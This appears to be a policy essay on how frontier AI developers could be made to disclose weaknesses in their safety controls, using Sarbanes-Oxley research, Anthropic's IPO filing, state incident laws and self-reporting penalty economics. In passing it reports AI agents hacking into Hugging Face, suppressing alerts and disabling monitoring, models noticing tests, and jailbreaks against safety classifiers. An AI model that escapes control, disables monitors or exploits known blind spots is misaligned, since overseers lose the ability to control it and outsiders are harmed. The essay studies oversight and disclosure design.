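Some investors seem to have acted before the audited report came out. *Informed Trade and the Market (Non-)Reaction to SOX 404 Material Weakness Disclosures* (Cassell, Kleppe and Pierce, 2022) found that frequently trading institutions cut their holdings in companies whose auditors were about to report a material weakness, and that prices fell before the report. On the day of the report, abnormal returns were 0.27 to 0.29 percentage points lower for companies that had seen little of this selling than for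 those that had seen a lot, a difference of $27 million to $29 million for a company worth $10 billion. The paper concludes that investors value the audit, but that the price has usually moved by the time the report appears. The institutions may have heard about the weakness from managers, or may have been better at spotting trouble.

Disclosures that arrive with other bad news are hard to interpret. Of 64 special filings that revealed a control weakness under Section 302, 34 also announced a change of auditor and 13 a restatement. In 98 cases with no other important news, shares fell by about 1.2 percent over three days relative to shares of similar-sized companies. In the 41 of these cases that involved a material weakness, they fell by about 2.5 percent. The samples are small, but investors seem to have distinguished serious weaknesses from minor ones. Price changes were also related to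 how vague the disclosure was.

Kim and Park (2009), in *Market uncertainty and disclosure of internal control deficiencies*, found a milder price reaction when a disclosure reduced uncertainty, which they measured partly by daily swings in the share price. The benefit was greatest when a company volunteered a weakness that was not material, especially after something suspicious had already happened. Such a company may reassure investors by showing that the problem is smaller than they feared. This is a reason to give details, though details don't help a company whose problem is worse than investors feared.

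A company might also hope that an early warning would limit the fall in its share price if it later had to restate its accounts. Li, Park and Wynn (2018), in *Investor reactions to restatements conditional on disclosure of internal control weaknesses*, tested this on companies whose errors they could link to weak controls. Companies that had disclosed the weakness in time still had negative abnormal returns in the three days around the restatement. They conclude that the restatement confirmed investors' doubts about the controls, and they found no sign that the warning had reduced the losses. The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse weaknesses, which would make early disclosure look more harmful than it was. Either way, a developer has little evidence that investors will later reward it for an early warning.

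### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the SEC. According to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered "risk factors", the things that could hurt investors. SpaceX had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing to them.

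Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the filing mentioned the difficulty of assessing models that behave unexpectedly and may notice they are being monitored.

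These warnings are unusually frank for a company selling shares, but critics wanted more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti objected that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else.

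A more basic problem for a disclosure rule is that a risk factor states what could go wrong. A company that warns its safety measures may fall behind has not disclosed whether a particular monitor works today. The accounting equivalent would be replacing the Section 404 assessment with a warning that published figures sometimes contain errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August for a different audience, comes closer. It describes in detail how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and has a separate part on the limitations of that monitoring.

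Anthropic will have to report on its financial controls, but SEC rules let a newly listed company leave both the management assessment and the audit of controls out of its first annual report. Anthropic's first assessment under Section 404(a) should therefore cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. The outside audit under Section 404(b) should begin with the same report under current rules, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) indicates on its cover that the company is not an "emerging growth company", a status that would have exempted it from the audit. The chief executive and finance chief must still sign Section 302 certificates starting with the first annual report.

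That could change, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt companies of any size from the audit until they had filed reports for 60 months. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that even GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of publicly held shares, would become exempt. Anthropic would apparently be exempt too, and its first compulsory audit of controls might then cover 2031.

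Even a full audit would leave out the safety controls, since Section 404 covers only financial reporting. An auditor would examine, for example, how Anthropic tracks its commitments to buy computing power, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put at $895.4 billion, but would normally have no reason to check whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts.

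The warnings did not stop investors from buying. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and on November 19 the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price. This shows little about how investors would react to a specific weakness, because Anthropic had given similar warnings publicly for years. Investors also have no reason to switch to another company's shares because of a risk of human extinction, since extinction would make those shares worthless too.

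### Why investors are weak guardians

Most of the people whom an AI model might harm don't own shares in its developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gap in a developer's controls has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders, and that courts would make the developer pay a tenth of it. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but shareholders bear only $50 million. If repairing the gap costs $100 million a year, shareholders are better off leaving it open, though the repair would bring society a net gain of $400 million a year.

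The gap would hardly move the share price either. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). An expected loss of $50 million is 0.0025 percent of that, far less than the price moves on an ordinary day. Investors might react more strongly if they took the gap as a sign of careless management. A fall of 1.8 percent, the average in the Section 302 group, would be a loss of $36 billion at that valuation. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage, but managers who feared even a fraction of it would have a strong motive to grade the weakness as minor.

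Anthropic's shareholders also have little power over its managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company warns voting shareholders they may have difficulty replacing directors and managers. This arrangement could protect expensive safety work from impatient investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance investors' interests against those of the people it affects. But investors who think the company is neglecting its controls can do little except sell their shares.

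### The case for securities disclosure

Securities law could still require some of this disclosure. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue that it is one of the few proven systems for assessing corporate risk on a large scale. They propose that the SEC explain which AI risks companies must disclose, require a yearly account of how each company manages them, and create a separate category for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. They also want the SEC to pursue companies that make misleading claims about AI.

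Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, which gives a company four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material to investors. They judge that the rule has made disclosures faster and easier to compare, and that companies seem to be spending more on cybersecurity. They found little useful disclosure about AI. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025, and almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results.

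A securities rule would be quick to set up, because listed companies already have lawyers, filing systems and a regulator that can punish false statements. It might also make companies' existing warnings more honest. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security failures without mentioning a flaw it had already found. An AI developer that warns its controls "could" fail may face the same argument if it knows one already has.

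One main limit of the proposal as a rule about safety weaknesses is that a developer can avoid it by staying private. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want Congress to undo changes from 2012 that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Before those changes, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. The threshold is now 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and the count excludes employees who received their shares as pay.

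The other limit is the test of what companies must disclose: US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important, and for uncertain events they weigh probability against magnitude. For investors, the magnitude is the effect on the company. The gap in the invented example, with its expected loss of $50 million, would probably fail this test at a company worth $2 trillion, even though it could cause outsiders $50 billion of harm. Strauss and colleagues see the focus on material effects as an advantage over arbitrary technical thresholds, which it may be for investors. Their examples of material incidents include major service outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. A separate safety rule would need to be based on harm to everyone.

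### Four possible recipients

In the earlier example, a classifier blocks questions about biological weapons but is switched off for customers who reach the chatbot through a cloud company. At least four groups have reason to want to know about this gap, and they need different details.

A regulator needs the most detail because it has to decide whether the developer graded the weakness correctly and whether other developers have the same one. But a regulator that holds descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses at every frontier developer is an attractive target for spies and criminals. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and traders profited from unpublished company news stored there. The developer should therefore leave working attack instructions out of its report and let officials examine them on its premises.

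Other developers need to know what kind of fault it was and how to test for it. If they sell through the same cloud company, their classifiers may be off too. They do not need to know whose classifier failed first, so the regulator can warn them without naming the developer.

Affected third parties are people or organizations that could suffer harm or help prevent it. Here they include the cloud company, which may be able to block the traffic within minutes. Hugging Face was an affected third party in the summer of 2026, when it had to discover for itself that OpenAI's agents were in its systems. Third parties need less explanation than a regulator, but they need it sooner, along with instructions for protecting themselves.

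The public has the strongest claim to know about a weakness but the least use for the technical details. Publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it would show people with bad intentions how to exploit it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a misaligned model might use published details to evade its developer's safeguards. This could happen if a description of a monitor's blind spots ended up in a later model's training data.

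Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. There is some evidence that confidential sharing improves controls. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (methods that work on almost any forbidden question), and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring also found several new vulnerabilities.

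Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for silence than protecting security. A competitor gains little from learning that an alert went to the wrong inbox. Competitors would gain more from learning how a developer divides its computing power or that it has begun training a new model. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research could push rivals to speed up as well. A weakness report can usually omit these facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* refers to one system only as "Model 2", which lets the company discuss the model's risks without announcing a product.

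Secrecy also protects regulators from criticism. California decided that the OpenAI incident fell below its reporting threshold, and the public could argue about that decision only because the companies involved had already announced what happened. If reports of weaknesses go to an agency and stay there, nobody outside can tell whether the agency reads them. Some public account is therefore necessary, even if no member of the public would act on it directly.

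### Existing deadlines and secrecy rules

The existing deadlines apply to incidents, but they are a useful guide to how quickly a company can report.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, urgent cases | Discovery that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
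| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SEC cybersecurity rule | The company's decision that an incident is material | 4 business days |

California's 24-hour rule usually applies only after someone has been harmed, so it protects people less than it appears to. A developer that discovers users can get dangerous biological advice from its model, but knows of no victims, would normally have no reporting deadline at all.

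When a disclosure deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. The SEC's four days begin when the company decides that an incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, but it can take weeks to investigate and still meet the deadline. A rule for AI should start the count when the staff responsible for a control have evidence that it isn't working, because a reluctant developer would delay deciding how serious the weakness is.

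The European code already asks signatories to report incidents in stages. A signatory sends a short first report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This lets the company report early, before it knows the cause.

California keeps most of what it receives confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, and developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. With only a few developers and perhaps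 a few incidents, the report may have to be so general that readers learn almost nothing.

The SEC's cybersecurity rule makes public disclosure the default. Companies can leave out technical details that would hinder their response to an incident, and the US attorney general can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The advantage is that someone outside the company has to justify a delay.

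### A schedule in stages

A rule could combine these approaches by giving each recipient what it needs at a different time:

| Stage | Deadline after discovery | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency warning, if people or outside systems are in immediate danger | 24 hours | Regulator and those at risk | What is happening and how to limit the harm |
| Early notice | 72 hours | Regulator | The control, the models affected and whether the gap is still open |
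| Full report | 30 days | Regulator, in confidence | Cause, exposure, evidence, grade and repair plan |
| Warning to other developers | When the regulator sees that others may have the same fault | Other frontier developers | Anonymous description and a test |
| Public summary | 90 days, or on repair if that is sooner | Everyone | What failed, for how long and with what consequences |

The early notice should fit on one page. A 72-hour deadline is short for a weakness that has hurt nobody, but developers covered by New York's law will need staff who can meet it anyway. Some notices will be false alarms, and a developer should be able to withdraw these without penalty by explaining what it found. Otherwise, its lawyers will want certainty before they send anything. The regulator could publish how many notices each developer withdraws, because a large number might mean either caution or an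 attempt to hide serious cases.

The 90-day delay before publication follows a custom in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Some AI weaknesses will take longer to repair. For example, a developer might have no good way to stop a model from recognizing when it is being tested. In such cases, the regulator should be able to postpone all or part of the summary for another 90 days if publication would help an attacker. It should publish the number of postponements so that they don't become routine.

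When the developer is a listed company, the staged schedule means some people will learn of a weakness up to three months before investors do. The selling that Cassell and his coauthors found suggests that this kind of information is valuable and tends to spread. Officials, auditors and employees who know about an unpublished weakness should therefore be barred from trading the developer's shares, as should anyone at a cloud company or rival developer who receives a warning. If the weakness is important to investors, securities law may require the developer to publish it sooner.

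### What a report should contain

SB 53 requires a developer's incident report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. This is enough for an early notice but not for a full report, because a regulator could not use it to check the developer's grade.

Sarbanes-Oxley filings show how much descriptions of a weakness can differ in detail. In November 2004 Aclara Biosciences told investors it had found "certain deficiencies in the documentation, design and effectiveness" of its financial controls and was repairing them. Investors could not tell from this which accounts were at risk or how badly. Two months earlier the software company ActivCard had said it did not follow a systematic process for closing and reviewing its second-quarter accounts, and had linked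 the problem to moving its finance department from Canada to California. Its investors knew which figures to doubt and could ask whether the move was complete.

The table applies the same contrast to the classifier, with invented details. A full report should contain every field.

| Field | Vague entry | Specific entry |
|---|---|---|
| Control and harm | A content safeguard | The classifier that blocks questions about making biological weapons |
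| Failure | Coverage was incomplete | It did not run on requests sent through one cloud company |
| Dates | Recently identified | Off from January 12; found on March 1, when staff first tested that route |
| Exposure | A limited number of users | 900 business customers, who sent 2.1 million requests |
| Signs of misuse | No evidence of misuse | Staff ran the classifier on the stored requests. It flagged 38, and specialists judged two to be serious attempts. The chatbot had partly answered one. Requests from the first 18 days had already been deleted |
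| Other controls | Multiple layers of protection | The chatbot's training to refuse; in tests it still answered 6 of 50 dangerous questions |
| Grade | Low risk | Reportable, with the calculation and the name of the person who approved the grade |
| Earlier claims affected | (blank) | The February risk assessment assumed that the classifier covered every route |
| People told | Relevant stakeholders | The cloud company, on March 1 |
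| Next step | We are enhancing our controls | The route stays closed until the classifier blocks 299 test requests in a row |

The entry on misuse is probably the easiest to fudge. "No evidence of misuse" can mean that specialists searched every request and found nothing, or that nobody looked. The specific entry shows that the developer cannot know what happened in the first 18 days, which a regulator should consider when judging how serious the gap was.

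The field for earlier claims is unusual, but outsiders may need it most. A government agency or business customer that relied on the February assessment has to know that part of it was wrong. The field would partly serve as a restatement.

A regulator would also need background information that does not change with each weakness. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how long their internal models usually run without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These figures would help the regulator judge how often a model has the chance to exploit a broken control. Developers could send them every three months with the summaries that California already requires.

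The public summary can be much shorter than the full report and still be specific:

> From January 12 to March 1, a safeguard against biological misuse did not run for some business customers. We found two serious attempts at misuse, and our model partly answered one of them. We no longer have records for the first 18 days. The safeguard now works, and we have corrected our February risk assessment.

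This version omits the name of the cloud company and the questions that got past the chatbot's training. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it because the gap is closed. Lawyers will still prefer the vague entries because they are harder to prove false. A regulator could therefore send back any report with a blank or meaningless field and treat it as late until the developer completes it.

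## Penalties for silence and credit for reporting

The reporting schedule depends on the first notice, which only the developer can send. In the invented example, a developer with a known weakness lost $46 million on average by disclosing it and $20.1 million by hiding it. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by making it more expensive to hide a weakness or less expensive to disclose one, and the accounting evidence suggests they will need to do both.

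### What happened to companies that gave a warning

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) also compared how often the 134 restating companies that had given a warning and the 525 that had not later faced SEC action, faced a shareholder class action, replaced their chief executive or finance chief within a year, or changed their auditor. The companies that had given no warning fared no worse on any of the four measures and better on most, though they should have fared worse if the law punished silence.

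| Event after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had given a warning |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

These figures come from an American Accounting Association press release, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, which does not specify whether they are percentages or percentage points. If 20 percent of the silent companies replaced a top executive, "15 percent more likely" could mean that 23 percent of the others did, or 35 percent. The higher figure is more probable because researchers usually report such effects in percentage points, but only the direction of the effect is certain. The evidence on SEC action is also weaker than the rest, according to Rice and colleagues.

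They suggest that managers who give an early warning can't later plead ignorance. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a UConn School of Business article on the research, explains that investors who sue over false accounts have to prove intent. Weber told the school that the SEC also has a much easier case against managers who have admitted knowing that something was wrong.

### Did the early reporters have worse problems?

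The companies that gave a warning may simply have had worse weaknesses. Severe weaknesses are hard to hide from an auditor and more likely to lead to lawsuits and dismissals. Suppose shareholders sue 40 percent of companies with severe weaknesses and 20 percent of those with mild ones, whether or not the company gave a warning. If 60 percent of the companies that gave a warning have severe weaknesses, but only 30 percent of the silent companies do, shareholders will sue 32 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second. The six-point gap would look like a penalty for giving a warning, even though the warnings had no effect on who was sued.

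To rule this out, Rice and colleagues adjusted their comparison for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted to the restatement. They also found the same pattern when they looked separately at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting, where regulators would have most reason to punish a false statement about controls.

These adjustments account for the severity of the error better than the severity of the weakness. Two companies may each overstate their profits by $10 million, one because a decent check missed a clerk's mistake and the other because nobody checks anything. The second company's board has more reason to dismiss its managers. Replacing the finance chief may also be part of the repair, so a dismissal isn't always a punishment for disclosing the weakness.

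The evidence that silence went unpunished is therefore stronger than the evidence that candor was punished. Weber told UConn that the team started the project partly because they hadn't heard of any large financial penalties. In the invented example, even if the later loss were $100 million whether or not the developer had disclosed, disclosure would still cost 20 + 0.2 × 100 = $40 million, about twice as much as silence.

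### What followed OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, warned of court sanctions if it didn't, and asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely.

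The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a consumer-protection investigation on August 24. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, revealed a subpoena to OpenAI on October 1, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. A month later, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another subpoena from Delaware, whose justice department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. California sued on November 16.

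The states drew heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Alabama's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post and cites the post in three of its 16 demands. California's lawsuit mentions OpenAI's early-October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also used what OpenAI had told it privately, alleging that company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

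This fits Rice and colleagues' explanation, since each admission gave investigators something to ask about. But a single case can't show that candor hurt OpenAI more than silence would have, and OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the FBI. States were also pursuing OpenAI for other reasons. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, reports that the group was already asking the company for documents in June, and Boone reports that at least eight states had sued it over harm from ChatGPT before California filed this case.

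California is also trying to punish OpenAI for saying too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

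OpenAI was sued even though it says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats this ignorance as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. If the court agrees, ignorance will be a weaker defense for an AI developer than it seems to have been for companies that restated their accounts.

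A fair test would compare OpenAI with a developer that hid a similar break-in and was caught later. Anthropic and Meta don't fit because they disclosed their own incidents. Openness may also have brought OpenAI some benefits. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of another AI company, who thought such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals.

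### The fines in current law

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek them. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither law requires a developer to report a weakness that has caused no harm, so hiding one would usually bring no fine.

Even if the laws did cover hidden weaknesses, the fines would barely affect a large developer's decision. In the example, the hidden weakness has a 0.2 probability of surfacing, and if it does, there is a 0.5 probability that someone can prove concealment. A $3 million fine adds only $0.3 million to the expected cost of silence, while disclosure costs about $26 million more than silence. A state could seek several fines for one episode, but disclosure would become cheaper only when the fines reached $260 million, which would take 260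 violations at $1 million each.

Older laws can be more threatening. California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under its general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. Reaching $260 million would take 104,000 violations, but California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices. These laws don't guarantee a lower penalty for a company that reports its own faults, so they make a weakness more expensive without giving the company more reason to disclose it.

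Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

The timing of a penalty matters as well as its size. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Optimal internal control regulation*, point out that financial regulators punish a control weakness only if it enabled someone to manipulate the accounts. In their mathematical model, a regulator chooses how strict the standard for controls should be, how large the penalty is and when to apply it. A manager then decides how good to make the controls, and after that how much effort to put into manipulating the accounts. Treating timing as a separate choice is useful for AI because the state laws mostly impose penalties only after harm occurs.

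Suppose only a quarter of the hidden weaknesses that surface have hurt anyone, and the regulator can punish concealment only in those cases. The penalty would then have to be four times as large, $1.04 billion instead of $260 million, to have the same effect. A regulator should therefore be able to penalize a developer for hiding a serious weakness that an inspector or employee has exposed, even if nobody has been hurt.

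### The theory of self-reporting

Economists have a standard argument for fining violators less if they come forward. Suppose a regulator catches one in five violators and fines each one it catches $50 million, so the expected fine for breaking the rule is $10 million. If the regulator offers a fixed fine of slightly less than $10 million to anyone who confesses before an investigation, a violator does better to accept. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence.

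Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of giving violators a lower penalty if they report themselves. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect those violators. The violators also face a known penalty instead of the chance of a larger one, which benefits them if they dislike risk. Reporting a safety weakness has a further and probably larger benefit, because the developer can fix it, and competitors can check for the same one, before anyone gets hurt.

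The argument works only if the regulator also catches some of the violators who stay silent. If it caught none, silence would carry no penalty, and companies would have no reason to report in exchange for a reduced one. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Soreide, in *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement*, similarly conclude that leniency for companies that report their own crimes complements independent investigation and cannot replace it. They reviewed 50 corporate cases from five European countries and judged enforcement there too weak to deter crime as well as it could.

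Weaknesses also differ from the offenses in this theory because even a careful developer will have some. Fining every reported weakness would punish developers for testing well. A developer should pay no fine for a weakness it found through proper testing and reported on time, but it should still pay one if it skipped a required test.

### How large the penalty must be

The condition for disclosure in the earlier formula can be rearranged to give the smallest concealment penalty that works:

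F > (D/q + L1 − L0) / s

As before, D is the immediate cost of disclosure, q is the chance that the weakness surfaces anyway, L1 and L0 are the later losses with and without disclosure, and s is the chance that someone can prove concealment. If D = $20 million, q = 0.2, L0 = $100 million, L1 = $130 million and s = 0.5, the penalty must exceed (D/q + L1 − L0)/s = (100 + 30)/0.5 = $260 million before disclosure costs the developer less than silence. The table shows how other policies change that figure.

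| Policy | q | L1 | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | $130 million | More than $260 million |
| More audits and better protection for whistleblowers | 0.5 | $130 million | More than $140 million |
| Credit for reporting | 0.2 | $50 million | More than $100 million |
| Both | 0.5 | $50 million | None |

With both policies, disclosure costs 20 + 0.5 × 50 = $45 million, and silence costs at least 0.5 × 100 = $50 million. A developer that never looks for weaknesses also loses $50 million on average, because an undiscovered weakness is just as likely to surface. Finding and reporting the weakness would therefore save it $5 million, minus the cost of testing. A heavier penalty for concealment could not create this incentive, because it doesn't affect developers that avoid looking.

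Lawmakers should introduce credit for reporting, or a much larger penalty for silence, before or at the same time as the extra inspections, because a higher chance of exposure on its own makes hiding weaknesses more attractive.

Confidentiality is an unusually effective way to lower the necessary penalty. With the original figures, each dollar taken off D lowers the penalty by $10, because the developer is certain to pay D but has only a one-in-ten chance of paying the penalty. A dollar taken off L1 lowers it by only $2. If sending early notices to the regulator in confidence halved D, the necessary penalty would fall from $260 million to $160 million.

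For the largest developers, D could be far above $20 million. If D were $1 billion and everything else stayed the same, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion, which no state is likely to impose. Fines should rise with revenue, but a regulator of such companies would have to rely more on confidential notices and frequent inspection.

### What reporting should earn

The credit in the table cuts the later loss from $130 million to $50 million. Suppose the $130 million consists of $40 million to compensate victims, $10 million in lost business and $80 million in fines, punitive damages and settlements with states and investors. Credit could remove the $80 million, while the developer would still compensate everyone it had harmed.

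A regulator whose largest fine is $1 million can't save a developer $80 million on its own, so most of the credit for reporting would have to come from limits on lawsuits. A legislature could bar plaintiffs and other government agencies from using the report itself to prove that the developer had known about the weakness or been negligent. They could still use the underlying logs and test results and question the engineers, because otherwise a developer could protect any embarrassing document by attaching it to a report. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. Someone who falls on a broken step generally can't use the owner's later repair to prove negligence.

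Credit should shrink as the report gets later:

| What the developer did | Fine for the weakness | Can others use the report to prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time, before any outsider knew | None, unless it had skipped a required test | No |
| Reported late, but before any outsider knew | Half | No |
| Reported only after an outsider had found the weakness | Full | Yes |
| Reported on time, but had the same failure before | Full | Yes |
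| Hid the weakness | Full, plus the concealment penalty | There is no report to use |

If these rules had applied, OpenAI would have earned full credit for a notice in late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Its announcement on July 21 would have earned none, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier. In either case, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face compensation for any damage.

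The exclusion for repeat failures should apply only when the same control fails in the same way after the developer has declared it fixed. If the exclusion covered any fault in a monitor, developers would lose their credit after the first report and have little reason to send a second.

American aviation has used a comparable bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can send a confidential report to NASA within ten days and normally avoid a fine or suspension from the Federal Aviation Administration. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have committed another violation in the past five years. The comparison is imperfect because pilots also value the reports as a way to warn one another, and a pilot has much less at stake than an AI company.

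Similarly, under a US Justice Department policy revised in May 2025, a company can avoid prosecution if it voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates, fixes the problem and meets other criteria, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*.

A state can make such a promise only for itself. If California had agreed not to use OpenAI's reports, Alabama could still have based its subpoena on them. A developer deciding whether to report has to consider every state where it has customers, as well as federal agencies and private plaintiffs. Credit large enough to matter therefore probably requires a federal law. States could agree to honor one another's promises, but the credit would lose most of its value if just a few large states refused.

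### Proving concealment

The chance of proving concealment, s, is as important as the size of the penalty. If s rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the original example, the penalty needed would fall from $260 million to $162.5 million. A regulator can raise s by deciding in advance what counts as proof.

The clearest evidence would be an internal message, ticket or test result that described the weakness and reached someone responsible for reporting it, who then did not report it by the deadline. A signed certificate that omitted the weakness would strengthen the case, as would a grade lowered without new evidence, especially shortly before a release or a funding round.

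If enforcement relies heavily on documents, staff could learn not to write things down, and the developer with the worst records would be the hardest to punish. A developer with no record of a required test should therefore face a presumption that the test would have revealed the weakness and that the company knew about it. The company could rebut this by showing that the weakness did not exist at the time or that the test would have missed it.

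An honest mistake in grading should not count as concealment. Suppose a developer records a broken monitor as a significant deficiency, explains its reasoning and shows the entry to its auditor, but the regulator later decides that the weakness was reportable. The regulator should correct the grade and require a report without imposing the concealment penalty. Otherwise developers would report every doubtful case to protect themselves, and the regulator would receive the many trivial reports that a middle grade is supposed to prevent.

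### Does credit license carelessness?

Credit for reporting could reduce a developer's incentive to prevent weaknesses. A company that expects to be forgiven for weaknesses it reports might spend less on its controls and rely on reporting instead.

Whether this happens depends on the total cost of a weakness to the developer. Under the original figures, a developer hides the weakness and loses $20.1 million, so it would spend up to that amount to prevent one. With credit and a q of 0.5, it reports the weakness and loses $45 million. It would then spend up to $45 million on prevention, more than twice as much, even though the penalty for reporting is lower than before.

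But the objection would hold if the rule were generous and enforcement weak. Suppose q stays at 0.2, credit cuts L1 to $50 million and confidentiality cuts D to $5 million. Disclosure then costs only 5 + 0.2 × 50 = $15 million. Developers would report, but a developer that would have spent $18 million to prevent the weakness under the old rules would no longer do so. A $5 million charge for weaknesses that the developer could easily have avoided would bring the cost of disclosure back to $20 million, still slightly below the cost of hiding. The discount should be just large enough to make reporting worthwhile, which is Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning applied in reverse.

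A company can get credit for reporting a weakness without protecting the people who caused it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* (2019) describes a model in which a manager decides whether to commit a crime and the board then decides whether to investigate. If the board finds and reports the crime, the company gets a reduced penalty, but the manager may face prosecution. A larger reduction gives the board more reason to investigate, which could make the manager more careful.

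The separation would be weaker at an AI developer whose founders both run the company and dominate its board, because they would be deciding whether to report themselves. Credit should therefore never cover an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate, even if the company later corrects it.

### Employees who break the silence

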